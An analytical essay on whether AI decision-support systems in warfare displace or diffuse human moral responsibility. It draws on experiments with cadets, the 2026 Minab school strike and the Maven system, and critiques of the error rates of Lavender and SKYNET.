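*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a journal article on the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, points out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will heed it. Its warning about that assumption is fair for a gunner who can see what someone is holding. But the workshop's analyst can't see inside the building and has only data that the program has already sorted. Her position is closer to that of the participants in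 the two simulated drone-warfare experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians, heard whether an AI agent agreed, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The agent's feedback was random, but they did not know this and trusted it far more than it deserved.

People can also take a machine's advice on a moral question without using it as an excuse. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with an assistant in command exercises. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, where sacrificing all the civilians would mean 4 million deaths and sacrificing all the soldiers 6 million. When the assistant advised them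 to minimize total deaths, 49 percent of those with the robot changed their answers, as did 48 percent of those with the person. When it then advised them to minimize civilian deaths, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again.

The cadets rarely wrote that they were just following the assistant, and such remarks never exceeded 8 percent of their explanations. They gave reasons of their own, such as that one option had the fewest deaths or that soldiers had "signed up to fight". They may not have wanted to admit that they had deferred to a robot, and some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked the question again. But the advice came with a reason, so cadets who accepted that reason had not necessarily handed over the decision.

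### Feeling less responsible

Researchers working with the Royal Military Academy in Brussels measured feelings of responsibility directly in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, working without help, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious AI. In the morally difficult cases the advice influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with both AIs. Advice to hold fire can't excuse a killing, so part of the drop probably came just from having a second opinion.

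In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. In the hard scenarios, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, and holding fire could lead to allied deaths. After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt from −100 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.11 with the AI and 75.22 without it. Time pressure had a smaller effect, and ratings averaged 70.82 at 4 seconds and 73.26 at 15.

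Six points on a 200-point scale is a small difference, and the participants with the AI still rated themselves much nearer to "fully responsible" than to "not at all responsible". The AI also had no reported effect on how often they attacked, although they could have deferred to it somewhat if the effects of its advice to attack and its advice to hold fire canceled out in the average.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar experiment, tested deference better because the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when they had the AI, and time pressure did not increase this. They again felt less responsible, but seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong. If that means they took responsibility back, they behaved better than Cummings feared.

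None of these three experiments compared the machine with a human adviser. A colleague's advice might lower felt responsibility just as much, or more, since a colleague can share the blame. Participants in the follow-up rated their responsibility after they had decided and seen the result, so their ratings can't show whether expecting to feel less responsible made anyone more willing to attack.

Dobos and colleagues describe how a soldier who fears remorse may prefer to defer to a machine because he expects to suffer less if the result is terrible. The best evidence for this is *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, an experiment in which people divided a sum of money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people used it more than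 selfish people did, as Bandura's theory would predict, because they had more guilt to avoid. But the participants chose whether to involve the AI, whereas a targeting analyst usually has to work with the program she is given.

### Who gets the blame, and what a log can prove

Outsiders judge a decision without sharing the feelings of the person who made it. In three surveys, *AI in the Sky* asked people about a strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. More than 80 percent said the strike should go ahead, whether a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently for the same choice. Seventy-two percent were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, which means many people are willing to blame a program.

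People who blame a machine don't necessarily excuse the person using it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among several parties, and some of them read that the AI was called Tony and liked to play the guitar. People who saw a mind in the AI blamed it more. Any blame given to the AI had to come out of someone else's share, so we can't tell from this method whether people excuse the humans or just blame the machine as well.

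Defenders of decision-support systems can argue that software makes responsibility easier to trace. Nobody could tell from a paper file how long an analyst had looked at it. A program can record when she opened the workshop's file, which images she viewed, what score the program had given and who had set the threshold that day. It can also record whether she ever rejected a recommendation. Such records could show whether Israeli officers really spent 20 seconds on a name. They would also provide evidence from the time of the decision, which the interviews with executioners lacked.

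This is a strong argument, but it depends on what the program records and who may read it. Militaries classify such records, and a log can show that an analyst opened a photograph but not that she thought about it. A log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. Cummings notes that the crews of Patriot missiles that shot down allied aircraft during the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. A log would show that an operator failed to press the button, but to learn why he had only ten seconds, an investigator would have to look for the people who designed the system. A log that covers thresholds, time limits and orders is fairer to the operator than one that covers only his clicks.

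### Making people answer for their choices

People may make a decision more carefully if they expect to explain it. Cummings cites a study by psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments of others relied less on what they learned first. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick required participants in a computerized flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, those participants followed wrong advice less often, overlooked fewer problems that the automated aid had missed and performed better overall. Training is a less certain remedy, since Cummings found conflicting evidence on whether it reduces automation bias.

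The flight simulation is good evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, but it didn't test whether accountable people feel more responsible, and nobody in it had to kill anyone. What people must account for also matters. American officers in Vietnam had to account for their body counts, and that made them less careful. An analyst who has to explain why she approved only thirty targets today will probably check each one less. To make her more careful, someone would need to ask her what evidence she had besides the program's recommendation, and she would need to know beforehand that they would ask. An inquiry a year later into the one strike that reached the newspapers won't do much to make her check the fortieth file of an evening carefully.

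Holding the analyst accountable also can't fix a flawed order. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the officials who wrote the procedures, not with a biased operator.

Machine recommendations probably strengthen displacement of responsibility, but the measured effect is small, and these experiments did not compare it with the effect of a human adviser. The effect may be larger in practice, because the West Point and Brussels participants all assessed the case themselves before receiving advice. An officer who receives a name from a program has usually never heard of the man, so he has no first opinion to give up. The strongest displacement still requires a superior who tells the officer that the program's recommendation is enough.

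## Who is responsible when many people and systems share one strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American staff attacked it as though it still did. Published accounts describe a long line of agencies, officers and companies that each did part of the work, which makes Minab a good case for examining diffusion of responsibility. None of them describes a superior telling staff to treat a program's output as an order, as the Israeli officers said their superiors had.

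### From an old label to a missile

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the account comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg published the fullest version in September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The mistake began when the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the American military, sent Central Command, the headquarters running the war, a code that marked the building as a military target. The New York Times reported this in March in an article that also ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Satellite pictures show that a fence had cut the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and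 pink walls. Reuters found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

One analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main American targeting database, which kept the old label. The age of the military's imagery, seven years according to a New York Times finding repeated by The Decoder, doesn't explain the mistake. Pictures from 2019 should already have shown a school, because in the commercial images that Bloomberg describes, the walls and entrances appear complete by 2017 and play markings are visible in 2018. Either nobody looked closely, or whoever looked trusted the label more than the picture.

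The site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old label. Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data, and officers use it to plan and coordinate operations. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it can also suggest targets, help staff rank them, and advise on the fuel and munitions for a strike. In earlier wars staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

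According to officials involved in the investigation, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to verify old intelligence again, and that senior officials had ignored them (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). CNN's Cohen wrote in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on Maven for the kind of warning that their seniors had already received and ignored.

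The site still had to pass the usual reviews, but confidence in the military label remained high at every stage, The New Indian Express reports, citing Bloomberg. No one from the team that assesses civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut most of the team's staff.

Adding reviewers catches far fewer mistakes if they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers would notice half of all wrongly labeled buildings. If each checks independently, with fresh pictures or an internet search, only one mistake in 32 gets past all five. If the last four trust the first, half get through. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) objected that the school had been on the "lists of verified targets". Anyone who receives a list with that title will tend to assume that somebody else has checked the targets.

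Counts of the dead differ. The most careful comes from Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, which by October had identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final figure of 156, including an unborn child, and withdrew an earlier figure of 168. Iranian officials had told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, and in July CNN was still citing Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, which may explain some of the early confusion.

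### People or software?

Former military officials were quick to blame people rather than AI. Three weeks after the strike, they told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a target list the military compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. They said AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that people had already identified. The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were at fault, but that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The officials called the strike a common human error with a devastating result.

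A similar error occurred in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. The planners relied on somebody else's check, as Central Command's staff later did with Maven.

The evidence on the other side came later, when officials who worked on the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, alongside the old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the loss of civilian-harm staff. These officials probably knew more than the people who talked to reporters in March. But they too were anonymous, outsiders cannot compare their summary with the full findings, and "overreliance" could mean anything from a misplaced assumption about one feature of Maven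 to staff who stopped reading the files.

No public evidence shows that AI chose the target. People had mislabeled the building long before Maven handled it. Bloomberg's account doesn't make clear whether Maven's software or its users ranked the site for the first day.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because it is people who rely too much on machines. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the system, warned Albergotti that the military might come to depend too much on machine outputs and skip critical human review. Albergotti himself argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a scan of public information could have found the school. That is plausible for a program built to look for schools, but Maven already had the site and, as far as anyone has reported, raised no alarm. After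 the strike, Palantir added functions that check the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. The check was therefore feasible, but before February some staff had only assumed that Maven was doing it.

### Everyone has someone to point to

Staff who worked on paper could already blame one another. With software, they can also blame the people who maintain the databases and decide which ones to connect, the company that sells the program, and the developers of any AI model inside it. The table lists the main participants at Minab, the part each reportedly played, and the party each could blame.

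| Participant | Reported part | Could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | logged the changes to the site | whoever left the systems unconnected |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | sent the outdated label | Central Command, which had to check what it received |
| Central Command staff | made the coordinates and worked in Maven | the agency's label, or Maven |
| Senior commanders | bypassed warnings about old data | the administration, which wanted an overwhelming first day |
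| Palantir | supplied and maintained Maven | the government, which supplied the data |
| Anthropic | made Claude, an AI model that works with Maven | the officer who made the decision |

Only Palantir and Anthropic are known to have made these arguments in public. The others are inferences from the reported facts.

The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 and recorded it has a very good excuse. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings have the weakest, because they knew that the intelligence was old and could have ordered someone to look again. If CNN's sources are right, responsibility at Minab is less diffuse than the table makes it look, because the long list of participants hides the few who had both the information and the authority to stop the strike.

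Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They also said that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. An officer using the software has probably never read the contract, so the contract can settle who is liable without the officer learning what the program leaves unchecked. Palantir employees, including former senior military officials, work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They may have been well placed to learn what users wrongly expected of it, though nobody has reported that they did.

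The developer of a model is further from the strike. Accounts of what Claude did in the war vary. The New York Times wrote that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti wrote that it scanned and summarized documents, while a commentary in War on the Rocks said Maven and Claude together helped generate and prioritize targets. None of these accounts links Claude to the Minab file. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to select targets in Iran. Amnesty accused him of shifting the blame to an unnamed human decision-maker. He may have been telling the truth, since a supplier often can't see how a military uses its product on classified networks, but the company did choose to supply the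 model.

It would make more sense to leave responsibility for a target with the officers who approve it, and to hold vendors responsible for telling users exactly what their software does and does not check. Sharing responsibility for the target would give vendors and developers more reason to look for mistakes, and they alone can change the software. But each new responsible party gives a commander someone else to blame. A commander who could say that Palantir had vetted the building would have a better excuse than any that Central Command has now. Palantir's new checking functions carry the same risk, because staff will now be partly right to expect Maven to catch stale data.

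Each person's responsibility also does not shrink as more people take part. If two officers each knew that the data was old and could have stopped the strike, both are fully responsible for letting it go ahead. Diffusion of responsibility, in Bandura's sense, is about how responsible people feel, and that feeling can weaken while their actual responsibility stays the same.

### What the rules assign, and to whom

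The rule of precaution requires the attacker to check the target and, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out, to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. In September 2026 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in this duty at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That wording matters because courts do not generally convict individuals of war crimes for carelessness alone. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding, and its finding against a state does not settle which officers, if any, a court should try.

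Within the American military, officers at Central Command must check what the intelligence agencies send them, and intelligence officers are supposed to update old Defense Intelligence Agency data with newer imagery. This rule applied to the school, but the duty falls on a large group of officers, and reporters have not learned which of them, if any, was assigned to check this building.

American policy on human judgment would have made little difference. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons, whereas Maven is planning software. Even if the Pentagon applied it to Maven, the strike on the school would probably have complied, because people reviewed and approved the target. Admiral Brad Cooper,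 the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports their view, because the approvals did not help when the people who gave them had no accurate account of the building.

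Governments have also been negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An agreement limited to such weapons would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, no matter how much officers relied on their recommendations.

That leaves an inquiry as the usual way to work out who was responsible, and the military has at least begun one. A general from outside Central Command led it and interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to Cohen, the findings went in April to Central Command, which restricted access to a handful of officers. The command also never asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. An American official told Cohen that the inquiry had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike, which is a reasonable defense.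 The same official explained the long delay afterwards by saying that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of possible missteps, so the division of labor that made the mistake hard to catch also became a reason for taking longer to say who made it.

Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, without saying who made the mistakes. In July he went further and told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

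In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials meant to hold back the report until after the November elections, although it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a clause in the House of Representatives' defense bill that would force the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. The clause is weak because the 30 days start only when the Pentagon says the investigation is complete, and it says the investigation is still going on. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike.

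The commentary in War on the Rocks warns that such inquiries would be impossible if an AI system nominated targets in a way no one could trace. In the Minab case, however, investigators could find the old label, the analyst's remarks and the warnings because people had recorded them all. The public lacks the answer more because of secrecy than because of software. A simpler safeguard would be to record in each target file which officer last confirmed what the building was, when, and from what source. An officer who had to sign that the building was a naval facility would have had good reason to look at a recent picture.

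Machine recommendations probably strengthen diffusion of responsibility, but we can't tell from Minab by how much. Even without AI, the planners who struck the embassy in Belgrade relied on a check that nobody had done. Maven added another supposed checker, along with companies that did not consider the check their job. Nobody has published how any participant in the Minab strike felt about their share of it. The best evidence may be in interviews that Central Command is withholding.

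## Does a machine's apparent objectivity make killing feel permitted?

An officer can accept that a strike is his own decision and still feel easier about it because a program proposed the target. He thinks he decided well because he sees the procedure as impartial. If the strike goes wrong, an officer who has displaced responsibility will blame the system, but this officer will defend the decision and cite the program's score. Holding him accountable may do little to change his behavior, because he already believes the score justifies his choice.

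### Why numbers reassure officials

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call the ideal behind this confidence mechanical objectivity. In *Objectivity* (2007) they traced it to nineteenth-century scientists who tried to keep their own judgment out of their pictures of nature. The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he saw that they were uneven and that he had been treating the irregular ones as accidents. Daston and Galison distinguish objectivity from accuracy. Some scientists preferred a blurred photograph even to a more accurate drawing, because no artist had interfered with the photograph.

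Theodore Porter asked why governments adopted a similar ideal. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His main American example in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) was the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbors. Railroads, power companies and rival agencies kept challenging its choice of projects, and the Corps defended itself with ever stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, whose prestige was more secure, also calculated but kept more discretion.

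Targeting staff also have to worry about critics, including lawyers, journalists and courts. Critics are likely to dispute an officer's claim that a man looked like a fighter, whereas "he scored 92" sounds like a measurement. Porter's history therefore complicates the case for accountability, because staff who expect an inquiry have more reason to rely on scores if inquiries accept them as a justification.

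Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) attributes automation bias partly to a belief that digital tools are more neutral than people. Evidence from the West Point cadets gives this explanation limited support, since they deferred to a human analyst about as often as to an AI. A reputation for thorough testing reassured them more than the fact that the adviser was a machine.

### The choices inside a score

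People make several decisions before a program can score anyone, starting with which examples to train it on. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning, in which the program has a list of people the army considers militants but no matching list of confirmed civilians. A high score therefore means only that someone resembles the people the army listed.

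A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defense workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. Suppose a civil defense worker drives to bombed buildings at all hours and phones the same dozen colleagues every night. A program trained on his records will tend to raise the scores of other people with similar patterns, including ambulance drivers.

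Commanders also have to decide who belongs to an armed group. Another source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. Human Rights Watch points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and that equally broad definitions in training data would put civilians at risk.

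The law permits an attack on someone who carries ammunition for an armed group, but the characteristics a program uses to raise someone's score are usually ones that tend to go with membership, such as frequent changes of phone. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls these substitutes proxy features. A uniform is also a proxy, and a very good one. When fighters dress like civilians, an army has only weak proxies, which are more informative in combination but never certain.

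The last decision is how closely a person must match the profile to be marked as a militant. Wolf imagines a profile so precise that 99 percent of the people who match it fully are militants, although only half of all militants match it fully. A commander who insists on a full match will miss half the militants. If he accepts a partial match, he will find more militants but wrongly mark more civilians. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how many civilians to endanger for each additional militant found.

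B. recalled that staff lowered Lavender's cut-off when targets ran short. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) interviews the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has studied the system. Rehak says the army adjusted the cut-off to the aircraft and bombs it had available. The supply of aircraft and bombs does not affect the chance that a man is a fighter. But Rehak goes too far when he concludes that the targets never had a real basis, since a high score might still be good evidence against a particular man.

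### What Lavender's 10 percent measured

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. If the other 10 percent were wrong and that rate held for all 37,000 people marked at the peak, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people.

The army deserves some credit for the check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess military AI, so a sample of real cases is one of the better tests available. Sampling error is a minor problem. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate was probably between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people.

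A bigger problem is that an error rate applies only to the cut-off at which staff measured it. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 1,000 of them are civilians, an error rate of 10 percent. Another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, and 3,000 of those are civilians. Lowering the cut-off to 80 raises the error rate for the whole list to 20 percent. But officers who have already bombed the first group will take all their new targets from the second, where the rate is 30 percent. An officer who still believes the program is 90 percent accurate then underestimates his mistakes by a factor of three. These numbers are invented, but the way such scores work means that lowering the cut-off raises the error rate. None of +972's sources described a new check after the cut-off fell.

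It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. +972 reports that the sample tested whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas", yet it then describes the remaining 10 percent as people outside its military wing. A police officer who works for the Hamas government is affiliated with Hamas but is not in its military wing. The staff presumably compared Lavender's choices with the army's own files, so a man wrongly listed in those files would have counted as a correct answer.

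A correct name can also lead to the wrong person, for instance when a target has given his phone to a son or brother, which B. called a common error. The sample check, as reported, did not test for this. It also did not measure how many militants Lavender missed. Nor did it measure how often analysts working without Lavender would have been wrong about the same people, so nobody can tell whether Lavender was better or worse than the method it replaced.

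The Israeli military disputes that algorithms decide its strikes. In *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'*, a military source told the news agency JNS that including a person in Lavender "does not identify that person as a target", and that after the analysts, an intelligence officer, planners, lawyers and a commander all review a strike. Such reviews could have removed many of the errors. However, +972's sources described only one check for suspected junior militants, listening for a man's voice, and it would not have saved a man who was wrongly marked.

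One of those sources said that the result of the sample check became a rule, and that officers who were unsure about a name went ahead anyway because they knew that "statistically it's fine". The sample check can show that the list is mostly right, but an officer who approves forty names a day at that error rate should expect four of them to be wrong. The rule of precaution applies to each target, and an average for the list does not verify any particular name.

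### SKYNET and the rare courier

The American program SKYNET shows how much a percentage can leave out. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, used it to look for al-Qaeda couriers by analyzing the travel and calling patterns of phone users in Pakistan. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015, gives some of the program's error rates.

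The NSA slides describe a test with only seven pairs of identifiers from the phones of known couriers. The analysts held back one pair at a time, trained the program on the rest and checked whether it could find that pair. For comparison they used 100,000 random Pakistani phone identifiers, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. With the cut-off set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random identifiers.

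The NSA had phone records from about 55 million people. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that a false positive rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 99,000 people wrongly flagged. In its slides, the NSA also claimed a rate of 0.008 percent in some tests, which would still mean 4,400 people.

The reason is that couriers are rare. Nobody outside the agency knows how many there were, but suppose there were 1,000. A program that found half of them would flag 500 couriers and 99,000 other people, so about one flagged person in 200 would be a courier. Even with a false positive rate of 0.008 percent, about nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent.

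Lavender's 10 percent error rate can't be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.18 percent because the two figures have different denominators. Lavender's is the share of marked people who were innocent, while SKYNET's is the share of innocent people who were marked. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, its error rate by SKYNET's measure was about 0.16 percent, almost the same as SKYNET's. Lavender's marks would be correct far more often than SKYNET's only because militants made up a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's. An official who wanted to reassure a minister could honestly quote either kind of figure.

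The NSA slides present another result as a sevenfold improvement over random performance. Of the 100 phones the program ranked highest, the agency had already selected one for monitoring, whereas 100 phones chosen at random would have included an average of 0.13 such phones. Some of the other 99 may have belonged to couriers the agency had not yet discovered, but this test could not show whether any did.

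Personal judgment entered the training data as well. To get more examples, analysts collected phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel. The quotation marks are the agency's. The program apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often traveled to conflict areas to report. His movements may have resembled a courier's, so the calculation may have been accurate even though the conclusion was false.

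None of this shows that SKYNET killed anyone. The slides describe experiments, and Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* acknowledges that nobody outside the NSA knows whether people reviewed the results or how the agency used them. The 99,000 is an estimate of how many innocent people such a score would flag, and those errors would do little harm if analysts used the score only to decide whom to investigate next.

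### Is this moral licensing?

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something questionable. In an influential experiment by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001), participants who had been given a chance to reject openly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a job suited a man better. The effect may be weaker than it first seemed. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) reanalyzed the published studies and concluded that journals' preference for positive results had inflated its estimated size.

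Licensing is easy to confuse with trust in objectivity because both leave a person feeling entitled to act. A licensed officer would approve a name he doubted because he had spared a family that morning, whereas an officer who trusts the score approves the name because he does not doubt it. In the testimony, officers described trusting the score or lacking time, and none described licensing. No experiment appears to have tested licensing in targeting. Researchers could do so by having some participants first catch an error in the program's list, then comparing how readily those participants and the others approve a weak case.

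Yuval Abraham, who interviewed the Israeli officers, gives a simpler explanation in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Many of the intelligence and air force personnel he spoke to came from Israel's political center-left, and he thought they needed a military objective, even an unconvincing one, to avoid seeing themselves as murderers. A name with a high score could serve that purpose.

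### Can a score restrain anger?

B. preferred the machine because it was cold, and there is a serious argument for his view. A program gives two men with the same records the same score, no matter who is on duty or what happened to that person's friends last week. Human judgment can be much cruder. Common Dreams' *Post-10/7 Rules Allowed Hundreds of Civilian Deaths to Kill Single Hamas Member* relays a former intelligence officer's testimony, from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, that the army brought in reservists with no intelligence experience and that they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. A program that weighed hundreds of characteristics might have spared some of those people. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should make more mistakes than people.

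William Grove and colleagues (2000) compared predictions by formulas and by experts in 136 studies of health and behavior, and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. But researchers in those studies could find out later whether a patient had recovered or a prisoner had reoffended. An army that bombs a house often never learns who it killed, so it has much less chance to correct its formula.

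Applying the same criteria to everyone can also spread a mistake. An analyst who despises civil defense workers distorts only the files he handles, but including those workers in the list of militants used to train a program distorts every score in Gaza. The program keeps an angry lieutenant from raising a man's score, but it doesn't stop angry commanders at headquarters, who control its settings, from lowering the cut-off for everyone.

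Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff school, accept in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that AI can reduce bias. However, they worry that commanders who keep deferring to it will lose the practical wisdom that comes from making hard decisions. They argue from Aristotle and offer no measurements, but the concern applies even to a program that is usually right.

A score would be a better restraint if commanders had to set the cut-off before a war and repeat the sample check at any lower cut-off before using it. They would also need to count an identification as correct only if the person belongs to a fighting force. Each step takes time and leaves fewer targets, which an army under pressure will be reluctant to accept.

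Machine recommendations probably strengthen moral justification, because a score makes a strike seem well founded to the officer who approves it. The evidence is a handful of officers' remarks and a long history of officials using numbers to justify decisions. No experiment has compared how willing people are to kill the same man with and without a score. The effect depends heavily on the accuracy figure that staff hear, and moral licensing remains unproven.

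## Does turning people into data make them easier to kill?

An officer who approves a strike on a man because he scored 92 may know nothing else about him. Critics of military AI often say that this dehumanizes the victim and so makes him easier to kill. Radeljić (2026), for example, argues in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that AI in a military without democratic oversight can contribute to dehumanization and mass atrocity. He does not test this claim, and a score may leave out everything human about a man without making anyone more willing to kill him.

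### Animals and objects

In *Dehumanization* (2006), Nick Haslam distinguished two ways of denying people their humanity. Seeing people as animals means denying them the traits that separate humans from other species, such as reason, self-control and a moral sense. Seeing them as objects or machines means denying them warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of their own. Haslam linked the animal form to disgust and contempt and thought it typical of ethnic conflict, while he linked the mechanistic form to indifference and thought it typical of technology and medicine. A doctor may call a patient "the kidney in bed six" without disliking her.

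Data fits the mechanistic form of dehumanization better, because a row of addresses and phone changes contains nothing disgusting. Such rows also make people interchangeable, which Haslam counted as part of seeing them as objects. To an officer working down a list of rows, it hardly matters which man comes next. But a militant's profile leaves him one human quality, because an officer who believes it sees someone with intentions, though only hostile ones.

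Haslam's evidence for the distinction came from ordinary life. In one study, participants associated artists more with animals and businesspeople more with machines. That suggests the two forms are real, but it doesn't show that associating people with machines makes them easier to kill.

### How a signature strike works

Armed forces killed people by profile before programs like Lavender. In a signature strike, they attack unidentified people because their behavior matches that of militants. Suppose a drone circles a farmhouse for a week, filming by day and in infrared at night, while other equipment picks up signals from nearby phones. Analysts record who arrives, who carries a rifle, where the men sleep and which roads their trucks take. They compare this record, called the pattern of life, with a profile of how militants behave, which might include armed guards and night journeys to a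 site already linked to a militant group. If enough of it matches, a commander may approve a strike on the men without knowing any of their names.

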